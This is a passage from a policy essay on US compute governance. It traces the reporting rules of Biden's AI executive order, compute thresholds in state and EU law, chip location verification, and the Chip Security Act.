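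Providers would have to compare records to catch such customers, but antitrust law may restrict this when the companies are competitors. Egan and Heim suggested official guidance on what providers could share, and cryptographic methods that let two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Shell companies would also be a problem, as they are for banks.

Banking also showed that unenforced reporting rules can achieve very little. Regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act for more than a decade, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore wanted substantial fines, rewards for whistleblowers and a specialist unit in the Department of Commerce.

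The main weakness of Egan and Heim's scheme is that a provider can identify its customers much more reliably than it can tell what they are doing. Training a model and serving it to millions of users can both take enormous amounts of computing, and confidential computing can prevent the provider from seeing what a customer is running. Egan and Heim hoped that providers could usually tell training from serving by the chip-hours involved and how the customer wanted its chips connected. They also mentioned that customers might one day offer proofs of training.

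The cloud rules in Biden's order applied only to foreign customers, whereas Egan and Heim's checks would have covered American ones too. Under the order, an American developer who rented chips would report its own training run, but the government would get no report from the cloud provider to compare with it. Providers would report on foreign customers, most of whom would not file reports themselves, so the two sources would seldom cover the same run.

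Egan and Heim suggested building on Trump's 2021 order, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough checks for those above the threshold. Microsoft had already publicly called for know-your-customer rules in AI. Given this shared background, the similarity between their paper and Biden's order is weak evidence that one influenced the other.

### How much outside advisers shaped the order

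The evidence of influence on the order is much better for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House until June 2022. He had earlier founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published Mittelsteadt's brief on verification.

In March 2023, the same month as Shavit's paper, Matheny asked senators to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). The proposals became more specific in Matheny's April testimony (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) and again in the June testimony (*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). In September, Alstott, a RAND colleague who had also worked in the White House, gave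 the Senate a longer list of proposals (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023).

| | Matheny, April | Matheny, June | Alstott, September | Biden's order, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters to report | More than 1,000 AI chips | More than 1,000 AI chips | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips | 10^20 operations a second (50,000 to 100,000 H100s) |
| Threshold for training | 10^27 bit operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations, for security duties | 10^26 operations |
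| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Not specified | Not specified | Defense Production Act |
| Customer checks | Through Pentagon cloud contracts | Through federal cloud contracts | For anyone doing a very large computation | For foreign cloud customers |
| Controls built into chips | Research "moon shot" | Research "moonshot" | Not proposed | None |

The resemblance is close, especially in the use of the Defense Production Act, which was not an obvious choice. The 10^26 figure is weaker evidence of influence. Alstott described it as several times larger than any previous AI system, so it was a natural round number for anyone who wanted to cover the next generation of models but not existing ones. The order also set its cluster limit far higher than either RAND witness had suggested.

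Matheny told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that the organisation's analyses had "informed" a major executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised the story and quoted RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday's reply that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results.

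Senator Ted Cruz gave a fuller account of the Politico story in a hostile letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). According to the letter, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4. RAND's spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both sides accept that RAND advised on the order, but they differ over how much of the text it wrote.

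Cruz went further and wrongly claimed that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model before and during training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, and suggested holding back models that failed. Section 4.2 of the order only required companies to report the results of their own tests.

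Critics also objected to who funded the advice. Cruz noted that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Muehlhauser worked, had given RAND $16 million for work on AI risks, and that Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while in the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan became Biden's special adviser on AI. He told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. According to the article, donors often support people who already agree with them, so the grants don't show that anyone was following a donor's instructions.

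Buchanan's recollections suggest that the White House did not need the monitoring papers to persuade it that compute mattered. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he traces his conviction to research from 2018–2020 showing that models improved predictably with more computing power. He and several colleagues brought that view into government in 2021 and spent two years on the chip export controls. There seems to be no comparable evidence that anyone drafting the order relied on Shavit's design, and none of the design's distinctive features appear in Section 4.2.

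### A survey, a draft rule and a repeal

Commerce began with a compulsory survey, and by September 2024 it had collected initial answers from major AI developers and computing providers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Few of those answers can have described a finished model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that month, reported that no publicly available model had reached the threshold, though companies had probably started building models that would.

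On 11 September 2024 Commerce published a draft of a permanent rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would notify the government every quarter if they were training models or acquiring clusters above the thresholds. According to the summary of the draft in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws, companies with nothing to report would have to confirm that too. This would have made the system slightly harder to cheat, because a company that had signed a false statement would have a weaker excuse than one that had stayed silent and later said it misunderstood the rule. The draft still depended on companies to calculate and report their own figures.

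Commerce never finalised the proposed reporting rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. He could do so quickly because an executive order needs only a president's signature to be issued or revoked. AGORA's entry for the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of AI* now lists it as defunct. The think tank Third Way (2026) later complained that federal safeguards for leading models had been "built up and torn down multiple times" since 2023.

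Its complaint came on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his own AI security order, Executive Order 14409. The order provides for the government to examine advanced models for national security risks 30 days before release, according to the Center for New American Security's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A classified set of tests determines which models it covers, based on what they can do in cyberattack and defence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. The order does not use a compute threshold. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order for keeping its threshold for covering models secret and for making companies' participation voluntary.

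A compute limit misses capable models trained with less compute. Testing what models can do avoids this problem, but officials can test only a model that already exists, so the 2026 order gives them no warning that a large training run is about to start.

### The thresholds that survived

Thresholds based on compute have lasted longer in state and European law.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
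|---|---|---|---|
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Large developers publish safety plans; developers report serious incidents | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |
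| European Union, AI Act | 10^25 operations | Developers notify the European Commission, test their models and reduce serious risks | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024, SB 1047, which would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. The ABC News article covers the dispute over the compute threshold. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model that size. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a measure of risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute conceded that thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor reason to do nothing.

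Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but lighter duties. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges could also treat training compute as one sign of whether a developer should have foreseen a harm.

The two state laws kept the compute threshold from Biden's executive order but not its main requirement, that developers tell the government when they are planning a large training run. The laws mostly cover safety plans, finished models and incidents. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold.

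The European law is closer to the original reporting proposals. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk" (the law firm Fenwick, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, so notice can arrive before training has finished. Jack Clark of Anthropic compared the European and American thresholds in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024) and predicted that developers above either one would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

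Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which is more than Section 4.2 of the executive order provided. But the Commission still learns about a training run from the developer's own calculation of the compute used, and the Act doesn't require chips to keep records that could be used to check that calculation.

A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would override state rules on how companies develop models, according to the accounting firm EY. In exchange, it would impose federal rules on leading developers covering transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers, and require outside audits.

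## From watching training to locating chips: export controls and the first bills

The reporting rules relied on developers to describe their own training runs. Export controls gave the US government a separate reason to want information from chips, because a controlled chip can change hands several times after it leaves the country.

Shavit had cited the October 2022 chip rules as an example of the blunt choices left to a government that can't see what chips compute. The hope was that verification would allow narrower rules. For instance, a foreign weather service might be able to buy advanced chips if it could show it wasn't training large language models on them.

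Without such evidence, the Department of Commerce had to regulate chips by their technical specifications. Its 2022 rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links, and Commerce dropped the link-speed test when it revised the rules in October 2023.

In the same revision, Commerce asked for comments on technical ways to keep restricted chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful models. This was close to Shavit's idea of limiting the connections between exempt chips. The request did not require chipmakers to do anything, but *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, took it as a signal that the government was interested in controls built into chips.

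### Chips that need a licence to run

CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working.

An operating licence would be a digital key for a single chip, and the manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. They would not renew it if a company had obtained the chip in breach of export rules or refused a legally required check. The module would also make owners install security fixes, closing a gap in Shavit's design, which let owners keep running old firmware between inspections.

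CNAS also wanted chips to support verification. A trusted execution environment could let a developer prove how much computation or which dataset a training run had used, without revealing the data. CNAS suggested that developers could use this to back up the reports that Biden's executive order required, and that later versions could help enforce international agreements. But it considered export control the most promising use in the near term.

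This changed the hardware's purpose from keeping records to controlling whether a chip runs. Shavit's firmware leaves the chip running, so an owner who complies loses only some speed and privacy. The issuer of a licence can disable the chip, which makes licensing a much stronger tool against smugglers but also much harder for a rival government to accept.

CNAS found that AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sold chips with many of the necessary features, but that most could not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It therefore proposed introducing the controls in stages. Firmware updates could add an early form of licence to chips bound for countries where smuggling was likely. The next chips would show permanent signs of tampering, which is enough if inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to reduce the need for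 inspections.

The report estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate security with 18 months to four years of serious technical work. Work begun in January 2024 would therefore finish between mid-2025 and the beginning of 2028. The attacks on secure enclaves in 2025 and 2026 make the early end of that range look optimistic, at least for protection against the server's owner.

Chipmakers also needed a reason to do the work. CNAS recommended an executive order setting up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology. More originally, it proposed that Commerce promise chipmakers better access to foreign markets if they added specified security features. For example, Commerce could agree not to extend the controls to more countries, or it could treat applications to sell to lower-risk Chinese customers more favourably. Chipmakers lose so much revenue to export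 controls that better market access could fund the research without public money.

CNAS also wanted the Commerce Department to grant export licences according to how secure a chip was, starting with less hostile settings. It wanted the government to pay outsiders to look for flaws, which could start with a public prize for breaking the security of existing AI chips. The United States would have to coordinate with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, because their companies are essential to making the chips.

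### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious project began later in 2024, when James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Aarne had also worked on the CNAS report.

The CNAS module would check a chip's firmware and licence. FlexHEG would add a separate secure processor that examines the instructions and data going to the AI chip and can block work that breaks a rule. The processor and the chip would sit inside an enclosure that disables the chip if it detects an attempt to open it. Outsiders could examine the secure processor's design, which matters if two countries that distrust each other are to rely on it.

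The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules are software. A chip might at first only have to report large training runs, and later have to stop any run that exceeds an agreed amount of compute. A treaty could require several governments to approve rule changes, so that no single country could use the system to switch off another's chips.

If it worked, FlexHEG would do much more than Shavit's logger, which lets inspectors discover a violation only weeks later. But the secure processor would have to detect a forbidden training run while it is happening, even if the owner has disguised it, and the enclosure would have to withstand a state that can take it apart in its own laboratory and practise on spare copies. Ansari's review of April 2026 placed hardware that blocks forbidden work among the least mature mechanisms.

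### Why location came first

While researchers worked on these designs, smugglers were getting chips past the existing controls. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) includes an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who studied the problem with two colleagues at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. It cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were all H100s in a single cluster, they could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a week if each ran at the speed Meta achieved.

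The real number could be much higher or lower, because the estimates build on cases that investigators have found, and nobody knows what share of the total those cases represent.

American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, and often don't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, any of whom can divert it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security looks for diversion using trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers. The bureau catches some smugglers this way, but not enough.

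To enforce export controls, an agency needs to know whether a chip sold to a company in Malaysia is still there, but not what the chip is computing. That is a far easier question than any Shavit tried to answer, and answering it requires less new technology.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

The leading method is ping-based location verification. It relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, about 300 km per millisecond.

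1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.

The signal has to go both ways, so the chip can be no further away than:

*distance = 300 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2*

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China or on Hainan, an island off China's south coast that is almost 2,000 km from Singapore.

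The chip is probably much closer than 1,500 km. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which lowers the limit to 1,000 km. Cables also take indirect routes, and network equipment adds delays. But a Verifier that wants certainty should use the larger figure, since a radio link can carry a signal faster than fibre.

A cheater can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows, so a smuggled chip can appear farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. The method is therefore good at confirming that a chip is close to where it should be. It is much worse at finding a missing chip, because a slow reply may mean only that the network is busy.

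Distance from the border also matters. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule out a chip on the Chinese side. Using several servers helps, because the chip must be within range of all of them. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. Light covers that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so small delays anywhere in the system can make the result inaccurate.

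Locating a chip to within twenty miles is usually enough to tell which country it is in, but the treaty systems described by Baker and others need more precision because they have to detect chips moving from a declared data centre to a secret one across town.

The chip must sign its reply, because otherwise any computer in Singapore could reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. If a smuggler used a computer in Singapore to forward the question to the real chip, the extra distance would delay the reply measurably. But location verification still has the weaknesses of remote attestation. If the smuggler had extracted the chip's private key, the computer in Singapore could sign the reply itself and pass the check.

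### What else could locate a chip

Feldgoise and colleagues compared timed signals with other methods, including inspections in person, by video or by post, inventory software, satellite positioning, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. They found the others not secure enough, and some also inaccurate or hard to verify.

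They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of timed signals and physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. As Feldgoise told Tavenner, timed signals still have serious limitations, and inspections remain a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result. A simulation also can't show how smugglers will adapt. The researchers expect tracking to deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but they think the size of that effect can't be known.

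Location checks don't show whether chips are being used for training. A cluster of H100s in Malaysia would give the same replies whether it was running a chatbot or a forbidden training run. The checks also don't show who is using the chips, since a Chinese developer can rent them over the internet without moving them.

The US government had to deal with such rentals separately. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued new rules on remote access (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers to have an unusually high risk of diversion. One aim is to stop Chinese companies from evading the export controls by using data centres in other countries. Egan and Heim had identified this gap three years earlier.

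Shavit's system works only if the Verifier knows about every chip. Location checks would help with this, because a chip that regularly confirms its location is harder to remove from the register unnoticed.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its lead sponsors in the House are Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged members to support it. The bill would require companies to secure exported advanced chips with a "chip security mechanism" that can help show whether anyone has diverted them.

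The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave the bill new urgency.

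The mechanism can be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure, so despite its name it doesn't have to be in the chip. The options include inspections of the buyer's premises, statements by the company, and location checks using timed signals. Commerce would decide which to require, and could require only one. Two of these options are the methods that the CSET researchers found adequate, but Commerce could choose something weaker.

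The committee's version also gave Commerce more time. Rehman (2026) compared that version with the May 2025 bill in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the relevant passages at length.

| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version of March 2026 | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year | December 2027 |
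| Companies must report failed checks and signs of tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Commerce could act before these deadlines. Rehman, who expects dangerous AI within a few years, thinks they are far too late. The schedule for stronger mechanisms is not unreasonable given CNAS's estimate that hardened chips could take up to four years. The first deadline is harder to defend if Commerce chooses timed signals, because for chips that already have private keys, that method needs mainly software and servers.

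The reporting rule addresses an obvious way to cheat by keeping a smuggled chip off the internet. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, companies would have a reasonable time to check or repair it before they had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security. A chip's failure to respond would then be a reason to investigate. Many unresponsive chips would be broken or in storage, so investigators would need a way to choose which ones to pursue.

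The bill applies to chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the leading developers are, and it seems to leave out chips already abroad unless their owners re-export or transfer them. This scope is sensible for a first law to find smuggled chips, but a register for monitoring training with the same scope would omit many of the chips that matter most.

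Section 6(c) of the bill would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, because a future treaty could use it. This provision is the part of the bill closest to Shavit's design, and it would be cheap compared with the rest.

### Whether chipmakers could do it

When they introduced the bill, its sponsors said the necessary technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

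Foster gave a different account in November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review in which he described technical discussions with Nvidia's representatives. He said they reacted to the bill's measures by saying "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

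Foster is promoting the bill and is the only source for these conversations, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia had already built something similar. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorised places.

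On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and to create a team to test the national security risks of its products. The announcement came three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no start date for the neocloud requirement.

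Martin reports that Fleet Intelligence already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's estimate, but far more than a laboratory test. It is therefore hard to accept the association's claim that tracking may be infeasible when customers cooperate. "Untested" is a fairer description when it comes to smugglers, who have strong reasons to remove the software or copy a chip's keys, because no public trial has shown how well the system works against them.

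The bill partly allows for this uncertainty by requiring reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. Companies would not have to do the impossible, but they could argue that a weak method is all that is practicable.

Another objection, which better engineering won't remove, is that hackers and hostile governments could exploit kill switches or back doors in chips. Nvidia's chief security officer made this argument in August 2025, writing that the company's chips should have neither. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip and mentioned American proposals to track chips. CNAS had argued that the mechanisms it proposed needed no secret monitoring or insecure back doors. A timed signal that the customer knows about fits that description, and it doesn't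 let anyone disable the chip.

Even so, a government that already suspects Nvidia's chips of sending information to Washington will find it harder to trust them to verify an arms control agreement. The more openly the United States uses chip security to enforce its export policy, the stronger the case for devices that both sides design and inspect, such as the network recorders that Cankaya and colleagues proposed.

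### Periodic audits and random inspections

The committee's version of the bill lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" among the permitted mechanisms. Rehman objects that a company with enough warning can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive, so inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

The objection is right about the wording but needs some adjustment for smuggling, where the incriminating evidence is a missing chip. To hide this, the company would have to bring the chip back or put a convincing substitute in its place. With advance notice, it might borrow chips from another of its data centres or put false serial numbers on older ones. If auditors visited one site a month, an owner with ten sites could move the same chips to each site before they arrived.

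Shavit's inspections were also periodic, taking place in regular monitoring periods, but their protection came from choosing chips at random and checking each one's burned-in serial number. If a company imported 10,000 chips and sold 100 of them to smugglers, auditors who asked to see about 230 chips at random would have a 90 percent chance of picking at least one that was missing. A good audit under the Act could work this way, since "periodic" audits can use random selection, but the bill doesn't require it.

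The larger difference is that an auditor under the Act would check only that the chip was there, while Shavit's inspector would also check the chip's log of what it had been training. An owner who trained a forbidden model on properly imported chips would therefore pass the Act's audit.

### From the committee to the defence bill

By late 2026, supporters were trying to attach the Chip Security Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. They needed one last approval, from Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave it on 3 December. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico describing this as Scott's first sign of support for the measures.

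Scott gave his approval shortly before opening the hearing with Huang. Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But he insisted that Nvidia itself had obeyed the export controls.

As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act had not become law. Negotiators were expected to release the defence bill's text within days, and its deadlines and permitted mechanisms might differ from those in the March version. An agreement among committee leaders can also fail. In 2025, with White House support, Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove a different chip measure from that year's defence bill.

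The same package includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and also cover Chinese companies that use such chips remotely. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

For China, the package combines closer tracking with a stricter ban, whereas Shavit hoped verification would allow narrower export rules. The Chip Security Act includes a similar hope for other countries. Its text, quoted in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*, says that better detection could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to international partners. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, which sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, similarly told Martin that his company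 would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect. This is close to what CNAS proposed in 2024. The Chip Security Act would help the US government find out that a chip had left Malaysia, while Foster's bill could let the government stop the chip from working.
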